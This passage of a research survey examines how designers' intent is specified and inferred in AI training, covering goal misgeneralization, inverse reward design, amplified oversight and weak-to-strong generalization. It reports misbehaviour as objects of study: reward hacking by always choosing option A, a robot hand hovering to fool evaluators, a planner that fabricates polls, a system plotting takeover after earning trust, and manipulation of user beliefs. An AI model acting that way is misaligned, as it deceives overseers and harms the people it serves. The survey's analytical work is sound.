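Later work replaces "low reward" with a quantity that anyone can calculate. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret, the difference between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

G<sup>R</sup>(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V<sup>R</sup>(π′; θ) − V<sup>R</sup>(π; θ)

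V<sup>R</sup>(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal R. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a maze in which a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum, it may well produce a mouse that always runs to the corner. More generally, they prove that when the share of levels that distinguish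 the true goal from the proxy is no larger than the error ε that training tolerates, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy goal after deployment.

Their remedy is to train for the worst case:

min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>Λ</sub> G<sup>R</sup>(π; Λ)

A second program, the adversary, chooses the mix of levels Λ that gives the policy the most regret. It would give the mouse that runs to the corner only levels with the cheese far from the corner, raising the regret from 0.01 to nearly 1. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is provably within ε of optimal in any mix of levels the adversary could choose. This adversary varies the situations while the reward stays fixed, whereas the cautious methods for reward hacking let an imagined opponent vary the true reward.

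Ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, both in the cheese maze and in a version of the keys and chests. In a third environment, where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the cheese maze, every method with an adversary generalized correctly at 1%. The strongest method, whose adversary could edit levels and was given the exact best return for each, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But when the same adversary had to estimate the best return from past play, the method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests, where a high return is hard to reach by chance.

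Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not need to know the proxy goal in advance, but they assume a reliable reward for the true goal in levels that distinguish it from the proxy. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those corner cases. An adversary might find that a maze with a red line and a yellow gem separates two possible goals, but it could not calculate regret until someone had decided which object earns the reward. The method can make a system apply a known intent in rare situations, but the designers have to supply that intent.

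### Predicting the goal without judging it

Brown and Young try to predict which goal an agent will acquire, leaving aside the question of intent. They trained some agents to reach a single object and many to reach two objects in succession, for 3 million steps each. Their first analysis covers 108 agents, and a later one covers 298, some of which had a distractor in their mazes that earned no reward. Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

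Their model describes an object by a vector φ, which marks its colour and shape, and gives it the value φ · S**w**. The ten numbers in **w** change during training, while the matrix S, which is the same for all agents, reflects how readily the network learns each feature. If training on a goal φ<sub>g</sub> without distractors raises that goal's value by some amount, the value of another object φ′ changes by the fraction

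(φ′ · SS<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub>) / (φ<sub>g</sub> · SS<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub>)

of that amount. With the numbers that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross raises the value of a blue cross by 63% as much as that of the red cross itself, and the value of a red ring by only 25% as much. This is the preference for shape over colour in numerical form.

When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a simpler version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. The researchers also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network. If such predictions became possible for larger systems, designers could learn before deployment that an agent would choose the blue cross, but they would still have to decide whether they wanted it to.

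### A correct answer that is always option A

Language models allow a cleaner test, because each question has a definite right answer in every situation. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options, and rewarded correct answers. Every reward was accurate, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A. The test used 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

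Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The larger Qwen2.5 models, given the same rewards, mostly kept solving the problems.

The models also wrote out their reasoning, which gives some evidence of whether they could still do the task. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but chose option A when 2 was option D. A language-model judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of that model's test answers. A stricter check that looked for the correct final number found it in 19%, so the true frequency is uncertain.

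Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with the correct answers in random positions. This is close to the quick tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition, though it had a different purpose. Some models returned almost to normal, which suggests that they had been capable all along. Others kept part of the habit. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions on other subjects, such as biology and logic.

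The habit also appeared on questions that required no calculation. Asked to pick a career, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose "earning money by killing people" in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Before this training, it chose that answer in 4% of attempts when it was option A. Swapping the options showed that the model was following the option's position, at least for this prompt. The first version alone might have suggested that the training had given the model murderous values.

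Mishra and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization, but it is a borderline case under both definitions. Suppose an observer considers four agents, each pursuing one letter, and four devices, each always producing one letter, and weights the members of each group equally. A long run of As then has a probability of 1/4 under either mixture. The agents do not explain it better, so it is not goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues require the model in each of their own examples to do nearly as well as possible at some "non-trivial task", and it is doubtful whether choosing A is one. The intended answer is beyond dispute, but whether the model has an unintended goal or only a bad habit depends on what the observer counts as a goal.

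## What the designer would have said or chosen

The multiple-choice experiment had an answer key, so nobody had to ask what the researchers would have rewarded on a new question. Most tasks don't have one, so researchers often ask what feedback the designer would have given. There are many such hypotheticals, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether a system failed and why.

### One failure, two classifications

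Two scenarios by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah illustrate the problem. Both involve pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In the basic scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests. Human programmers check each one and merge it (add it to the program) if it is useful, and the system earns a reward for every merge. The programmers make no mistakes during training. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to spend their days merging useless changes.

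In the deception scenario, the system also realized that it was being trained, and it wrote useful pull requests only to win the programmers' trust while it planned to take over.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify the failures in the basic and deception scenarios. They could choose "outer" misalignment, roughly a wrong objective, or "inner" misalignment, roughly a wrong goal learned from a suitable objective. Most called the basic scenario outer, and almost all called the deception scenario inner. These answers conflict because the deception scenario is the basic one with more information. Anyone sure that the deception scenario is inner should have called the basic one inner or ambiguous.

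Shah considered three ways to classify such failures consistently: comparing objectives, checking the training feedback, and looking for the main cause.

Comparing objectives gives two answers. If the design objective was the usefulness of the code as a programmer would judge it, the system pursued something else, which is an inner alignment failure. If the design objective was the probability that a programmer merges the code, the system got exactly what the objective rewards, which is an outer alignment failure. Every reward in training fits both objectives. They assign different values to a merge by a prisoner, and nobody had to decide what such a merge is worth. A researcher therefore cannot say whether this is goal misgeneralization without choosing a hypothetical. The dispute over InstructGPT's labellers arose for the same reason.

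Classifying failures by checking the training feedback requires no judgment about prisoners. A failure is outer if the developers gave bad feedback on the training data, and inner if their feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. This classification is practical because it points to a remedy, either a better feedback process for outer failures or more varied training situations for inner ones. It still requires some hypotheticals about training, such as what reward the system would have received if it had left out a requested feature to avoid a security hole.

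Looking for the main cause is meant for mixed cases, where the feedback was slightly wrong and the system also generalized badly. Often there is no single main cause.

### What counts as good feedback

To check the training feedback, a researcher has to decide what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, the programmers gave good feedback in both scenarios, so both failures are inner. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, the programmers gave bad feedback in the deception scenario, because they rewarded useful code that the system wrote to trick them. That failure is therefore outer. Under this definition, the basic scenario is ambiguous because it leaves out the system's reasons.

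By the looser meaning, the delivery company gave good feedback when it rewarded the system for matching the employee's 50 "gentle" labels. By the stricter meaning, all 50 rewards were bad if the system was responding to the red stickers and the company wanted to protect glass, even though every label was right. More careful labelling would not have prevented this, and somebody would have had to find out what the system was responding to.

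Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a standard of the stricter type. It calls behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, even if it could not put that factor into words. The factor must therefore be present in the system or its training process. If a system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral, the plan classes the harm as a mistake because it comes from a fact outside the system.

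This definition is also counterfactual, but it concerns what the designers would say about the system's reasons rather than its outputs. It still does not clearly separate bad objectives from bad generalization. The plan describes a version of the pull-request story in which reviewers miss subtle faults, lists both faulty rewards and flawed thinking by the system as possible reasons for the failure, and says the two may not be clearly separable.

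Rohin Shah concluded that researchers should stop classifying failures as outer or inner. He suggested that developers choose a meaning of "good feedback", build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the system would still act badly. This is sensible advice for building a system, but choosing that meaning still requires the developers to say what they want.

### Feedback that nobody gave

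Another researcher objected to comparing objectives for a different reason. Developers can often find out what reward they would have given in a new case by running the reward code on it or asking the labellers. But a reward that the system never received had no influence on it, so classifying the failure by that reward seems pointless. Shah agreed that this was a further reason to distrust the method.

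One possible reply is that a hypothetical can define a target without causing anything. The manager's opinion of where the violin should go had no effect on the sorting system, but it can still determine whether the system chose the wrong belt. Similarly, an examiner's answer key determines which answers are wrong even though the candidates have never seen it.

We can test this reply by imagining two companies, Northern Parcels and Southern Parcels, that both want to prevent breakage. They train identical systems on identical labels for the same 100 parcels, and both systems learn the sticker rule. The employee who wrote Northern's labels was looking for glass and would have sent unmarked glass to the gentle belt. Southern's employee was going by the stickers and would have sent it to the ordinary belt. If we compare objectives, Northern has a generalization failure, while Southern trained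 on the wrong objective.

The objection is right that the difference between the employees cannot explain why either system went wrong, because the two systems have the same history. But the difference does help predict the effect of further training. If each company trains on its employee's labels for the new parcels, Northern's system can learn to detect glass, while Southern's labels will reinforce its system's reliance on stickers. Southern therefore needs a different labeller or clearer instructions. Hypothetical feedback can thus define the target and help choose a remedy.

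Researchers who want to explain a system's misbehaviour can use a different counterfactual. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests measuring how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent it. If a few easily corrected rewards had a large effect, the rewards were at fault. If the system's inductive bias was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped, generalization was at fault. The answer depends on the model rather than the designer, so researchers could in principle find it by retraining, and different teams would get the same result.

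The measure depends on what developers can reward. If they learned to reward a network's internal activity as well as its outputs, more failures would count as faults in the rewards. The measure also requires knowing which behaviour was misbehaviour, and for unmarked glass or a violin, the only standard may be what somebody would have said.

### Which labeller?

A hypothetical verdict also depends on the conditions under which the labeller gives it. Suppose a model proposes a change that makes the delivery company's tracking page load in one second instead of four. Nadia, a programmer, has ten minutes to review it. The code looks sound, so she would merge it.

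She has not noticed that the change also deletes delivery records after 90 days. If somebody told her, she would reject it. If she then had a week to think, she would conclude that customers rarely look up old deliveries and that storing their addresses is a privacy risk, and she would merge it. But during that week she would discuss the question mainly with the model, which would give her true arguments for deletion and never mention that the claims department relies on old records. If she were kept from the model's influence and talked to her colleagues instead, she would reject the change.

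Nadia would merge the change as she is. She would reject it if she were better informed, merge it if she also had more time, and reject it if she were also shielded from manipulation. Each new condition looks like an improvement, and each reverses her verdict. A fully informed Nadia would have known about the claims department from the start, but describing her requires a list of all the relevant facts, and deciding which facts are relevant already involves a view of what the company wants.

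Developers can ask a real labeller for her judgement, but a model trained to satisfy her may do best as a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe. Many researchers therefore prefer an idealized labeller. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues aim for "amplified oversight", meaning feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons for the system's output and could reflect on the decision without limit.

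Nobody can reflect without limit, so developers need a procedure that approximates the result of doing so. One proposal is to have a second AI look for flaws. If a system writes a contract of several thousand pages, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but they could quickly judge a few lines that the second AI had flagged. To judge those lines, they would still need to know what the client originally wanted from the contract, which they would not learn from the procedure.

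Longer experience could also improve a verdict. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) gives the example of designing a transit system, a task too large for a person to evaluate directly. People might be able to judge a design in the very long run, for instance by watching economic growth for several years, but an AI system could learn only very slowly from such feedback. Developers therefore often use a short-term proxy. The paper proposes splitting the task into simpler ones that people can judge, with help from AI. Their combined verdicts may differ from the one a person would reach after years of observation.

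Even the form of the help can change a person's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI outputs. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The researchers could tell which kind of help was better because the claims were true or false. We have no comparable way to check which version of Nadia is right about the old records.

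The difficulty grows when a system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a system that can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob now wants the system never to show them, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. He rates the first conspiracy theory at −100 and, as a believer, each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the system does best by converting him.

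Using only Bob's initial ratings would prevent this, but if he started out as a believer, the system would work to keep him one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight rules for deciding whose ratings count, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One rule accepts a policy only if every version of Bob prefers it to the system doing nothing, and in this case no policy passes except doing nothing.

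The mathematics can't show which Bob is right, because the same numbers can fit a different story that suggests the opposite answer. If Bob were instead a reluctant pupil who comes to love music, many people would side with his later self.

A system can also use idealization to excuse deception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* imagines an AI city planner that fabricates polls and hides complaints because it believes residents would agree with its plan "if they knew better". One possible explanation in the paper is that the planner knows residents would object even with all the relevant information. "Knowing better" would then mean little more than agreeing with the planner. An idealized labeller can serve as a standard only if someone other than the system decides what the idealization involves.

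### A reward as evidence

A system could treat what the real designer did as evidence of her intent, instead of imagining a better designer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this with the proxy reward. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, so the reward is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but may be no evidence of what she wants in others.

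In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours quick routes and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

Each route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as its length and the number of grass squares it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w on these features, and the route is worth w·φ(ξ). Alice's true weights are w\*, and the weights she writes down are w̃. The training environment she has in mind is M̃. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true reward, in that environment:

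P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w\*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

Here π is the behaviour she expects from a robot that optimizes w̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. This is the likelihood. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible true reward after seeing the proxy:

P(w = w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w, and φ̃ is the average of the features when the robot optimizes w̃ in M̃. Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written, so the method compares her choice with the alternatives.

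Suppose the robot can take a dirt road of ten steps or a shortcut of eight steps that crosses four squares of grass, and each step subtracts 1 from its reward. Alice writes a proxy that subtracts another 1 for each grass square, which sends the robot along the road. She could have written one that ignores grass, which would have sent it over the shortcut.

| What Alice truly wants | Value of the road | Value of the shortcut | Chance that she charges for grass (β = 1) |
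|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1 per square | −10 | −12 | 88% |
| Grass does not matter | −10 | −8 | 12% |

If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she minds grass is now 88%. Neither route crosses lava, so her choice of proxy is equally likely whether she regards lava as harmless or disastrous. The probabilities for lava therefore remain at their prior values, and the robot should not take the lack of a lava penalty to mean that it may cross lava.

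The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. If it averaged over the possible rewards, and the prior made lava as likely to be good as bad, lava's average reward would be zero and the robot would drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across a sample of reward functions from the posterior. In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot avoided the lava far better than one that treated the proxy as the true reward.

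A harder version of the experiment had no separate feature for lava. The robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the proxy was based directly on these measurements, but did worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

In another test, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the new maps, one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. For the parcels at the first depot, the method would correctly keep both the glass rule and the sticker rule as possibilities, but it could not determine which one the company's system should follow.

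Inverse reward design has to take several things as given, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists as the proxy, the set of proxies the designer could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce. The paper also assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". This is plausible for lava, because Alice would surely object if asked, but less so for the manager and the violin.

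Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model of the designer allows for random errors but not systematic ones, and the prior must give some weight to a reward close to the true one. The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that Alice would like, such as a giant pot of gold.

### What the labeller thought she saw

People's feedback can also mislead when they misunderstand what a system did. For example, a simulated robot hand trained on human approval learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. The evaluators' approval rewarded hovering, although they thought they were approving a grasp.

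*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes interpreting feedback using a model of what the evaluator believed. If the evaluator approved of what looked like a grasp, the approval then counts in favour of grasping. Researchers need to know at least roughly what the evaluator believed, because with a wrong belief model they would credit the approval to the wrong behaviour.

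Even a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs can leave the evaluator's values ambiguous. The paper analyses an evaluator who correctly understands only some of the system's behaviour. When the value of any behaviour is a weighted sum of its features, the feedback determines the value of every behaviour if and only if each behaviour's features are a linear combination of the features of behaviours that the evaluator understands.

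The parcels illustrate this condition. Let (1, 1) be a parcel with glass and a sticker, and (0, 0) one with neither. Suppose the value of gentle handling is the sum of one amount for glass and another for a sticker. The first depot had only (1, 1) and (0, 0), so feedback there can reveal the sum but not the separate amounts. Unmarked glass, (1, 0), is not a linear combination of those parcels. Also getting feedback on one parcel of unmarked glass would fix both amounts, since (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1).

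This result helps in deciding which cases to show a labeller, but it assumes that somebody has listed the right features and that their values can simply be added together. The ambiguity also disappears if the evaluator, like the idealized labeller of amplified oversight, can understand everything the system knows about its own behaviour.

### Putting the intent into words

Researchers can ask a language model to guess the purpose behind a person's actions, instead of listing features themselves. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) applies this to robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot may learn only to pack paintbrushes, which leaves it with no sensible way to score modelling clay.

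GIFT gives a language model, GPT-4o, examples of what the person did and of other behaviour in the same scenes, such as a robot taking the shortest path. GPT-4o describes the difference as an intent, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether it plays the same role under that intent as an object from training. If it does, the robot scores the new object as if it were the training object, without changing the learned reward. For example, the robot scores clay as if it were a paintbrush, but ignores a toothbrush, which has a similar name to a paintbrush, and a dish scrubber, which looks like one.

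Amin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often it picked the behaviour the person would prefer out of two options. It beat methods based on similar appearance or names, as well as a language model that received no statement of intent. It outperformed the next best method by about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the others.

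The researchers wrote down the correct intents beforehand and generated the simulated demonstrations from matching rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can often recover an intent that people would find natural, but not that the demonstrations determine the intent. A paintbrush fits "pack art supplies", but it also fits "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude clay. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that the method does not yet abstain when the intent is uncertain.

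The language model breaks the tie with its expectations about what people usually want. If it saw 50 glass parcels with red stickers, it would probably infer that the company wants to protect fragile goods. That guess would even cover the violin, but it would be wrong if the company sells gentle handling as a service.

### Wants and errors

Inverse reward design, belief models and GIFT all rely on assumptions about how people's wants lead to their choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

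They assume that an observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. No record of behaviour could provide this much information, which includes the hypothetical choices that counterfactual definitions rely on. They then prove that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output π.

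For example, Maria ordered her coffee five times from the shop that delivers the next day. Several pairs predict these orders equally well:

| Reward | Planner | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery is valuable | Mostly sensible, with some lapses | Maria wants her coffee quickly |
| Everything is worth 0 | Does what Maria does, whatever the reward | Maria wants nothing |
| Whatever Maria does is worth 1, anything else 0 | Always picks the highest immediate reward | Maria never makes a mistake |
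| Whatever Maria does is worth −1, anything else 0 | Always picks the lowest immediate reward | Maria hates all her own choices |

Watching Maria in more situations would not help, since the last three pairs fit any behaviour. An assistant that picked the wrong pair could predict everything she does and still do great harm.

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest one (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair reproduces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three strange pairs add little more than a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length.

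The sensible pair, meaning a sensible account of a person's wants and errors, is probably longer because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

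The argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which any chosen pair of planner and reward has a short program. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

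An assumption about which wants are likely or which behaviour is roughly rational would solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. A common one is that people choose an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually pick good options and rarely make bad mistakes. This rules out the possibility that Maria hates everything she chooses. But it treats errors as random, so a person who repeats the same mistake will appear to want the result. Inverse reward design makes a similar assumption about Alice. GIFT gets its assumptions from a language model that has learned how people describe each other's purposes.

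Asking people directly does not remove the need for such assumptions. Maria's answers are also behaviour, and an observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with details as minor as the order of questions. Still, people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. Researchers could try to identify these assumptions and build in as few as possible.

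The result also affects the labeller who is shielded from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system overrides a person's wants when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores poorly by their own reward. Under this definition, an observer could recognize manipulation only after working out what the person wanted. They acknowledge that the definition is also too broad, because it counts failing to make the person perfectly rational as an override.

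How someone reaches a decision may provide evidence of what they want when their choices do not. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that loses only if he has four tens. She calls, matching his bet. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain this. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident manner that he has the four tens.

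If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Even then, the observer would have to assume that a variable named "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The parts of a human brain are not labelled, so an observer would first have to work out what each one represents.

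## Weak-to-strong generalization: intent as the answer a better labeller would give

To separate what a labeller wants from the errors she makes, an observer has to assume something about how she errs. Experimenters can avoid this assumption by choosing tasks with known correct answers, so that they can count every error. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization use such tasks to train a capable model on a less capable model's labels, then check whether the capable model gives the answers a better labeller would have given.

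### A small model as the labeller

The method comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They were concerned about future models that exceed human abilities. If such a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people cannot reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions. The researchers had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman model.

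For each task, they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the other half and made some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy, the strong ceiling, represents the best that the large model can do.

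The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the accuracy of the three models:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 41.5%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

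Burns and colleagues expected students to outperform their supervisors because a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks from pretraining. The labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much smaller model. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. These figures are old, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, but researchers still use the three steps and the PGR.

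### What counts as the supervisor's intent

Burns and colleagues want the student to learn "the intent of the supervisor" without copying its mistakes. The supervisor is a small network with no purpose of its own, so its "intent" here means the task that the researchers trained it on. They test whether the student learned this task by measuring its accuracy against the dataset's correct labels, which makes their definition of intent behavioural.

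Hardly anyone would dispute the answer key for a school science question, but in other tasks the key records people's opinions. Four of the language datasets concern moral judgement, including one on justice and one on utilitarianism. In reward modelling, the correct label is the answer a human labeller preferred. This experiment therefore treats human labels as the truth, although human labels are the flawed ones in the problem it is meant to imitate.

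Burns and colleagues use a different definition of intent for superhuman models. They assume that such a model will have a concept such as honesty, extrapolated "in the way we would endorse if we could understand everything" that the model understands. Under this counterfactual definition, the better labeller is an idealized version of ourselves. The definition requires the same choices about information and time as Nadia's review of the tracking page. The experiments avoid these choices because the answer key is fixed in advance, so a high PGR is not evidence that an idealized labeller would give a single answer.

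### Why a student might copy the mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the weak labels, mistakes included. With unlimited labelled examples, a student able to reproduce its supervisor would score best by copying it exactly, which would give a PGR of zero. As with the skin-lesion network that relied on surgeons' ink marks, the unwanted model scores higher than the one the researchers want. The student improves on its supervisor only because it sees a limited number of examples and does not fit them exactly.

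Burns and colleagues observed the start of this process. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

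Theoretical work on simpler models supports this account. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear regression with a teacher and a student of the same type. The student outperforms the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in an intermediate range, because it learns too little from fewer examples and picks up the teacher's noise from more. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that when data are abundant, a small image-processing network corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can get worse if training continues.

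How far students surpass their labels also depends on the pattern of the mistakes. When Burns and colleagues created weak labels by flipping correct ones at random, students became far more accurate than the labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. Real supervisors make systematic errors, which students can learn to copy. Larger students copied fewer of these than smaller students did, but this may be because large models are bad at imitating small ones. Future models will have read a great deal of human writing and may be very good at imitating people. Such a model could become a "human simulator", which reports what a person would say, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the model knows in human terms.

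The researchers tested an extreme version of this by adding to every question a sentence that revealed the supervisor's answer, so that copying took no skill. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

### Rewarding the student's confidence

Burns and colleagues tried to discourage copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers:

L = CE( f(x), (1 − α) f<sub>w</sub>(x) + α f̂<sub>t</sub>(x) )

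CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. For a question with two possible answers, f(x) is the student's probability for one of them and f<sub>w</sub>(x) is the supervisor's probability for the same answer. f̂<sub>t</sub>(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. Early in training, the weight α increases from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

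Suppose the supervisor gives a parcel a 30% chance of belonging on the gentle belt, and the student 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75 and a threshold below 80%, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's confidence in its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But in the test where every question revealed the supervisor's answer, the average PGR was only about 5%.

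*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea, as its analysis suggests that more decisive student predictions can help the student improve on its supervisor. But the loss strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, right or wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the loss on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 supervising the larger Qwen-14B. The PGR was −10.8%, compared with 3.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

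The threshold also contains an assumption about the right answers. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half the examples in each batch rounded up to 1, which suited their datasets because they had already balanced the two answers. At the second depot, 50 of the 100 parcels contain glass but only 30 carry a sticker. Rounding half of them to "gentle" would suit a company that wants to prevent breakage, but if the company sells gentle handling as a service, it would push at least 20 parcels towards the wrong belt. Giving the student the number of parcels that belong on the gentle belt therefore gives it some information about the company's purpose. In most of their tests, this balancing made little difference, but in a few it helped significantly.

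### Where the correct answers enter

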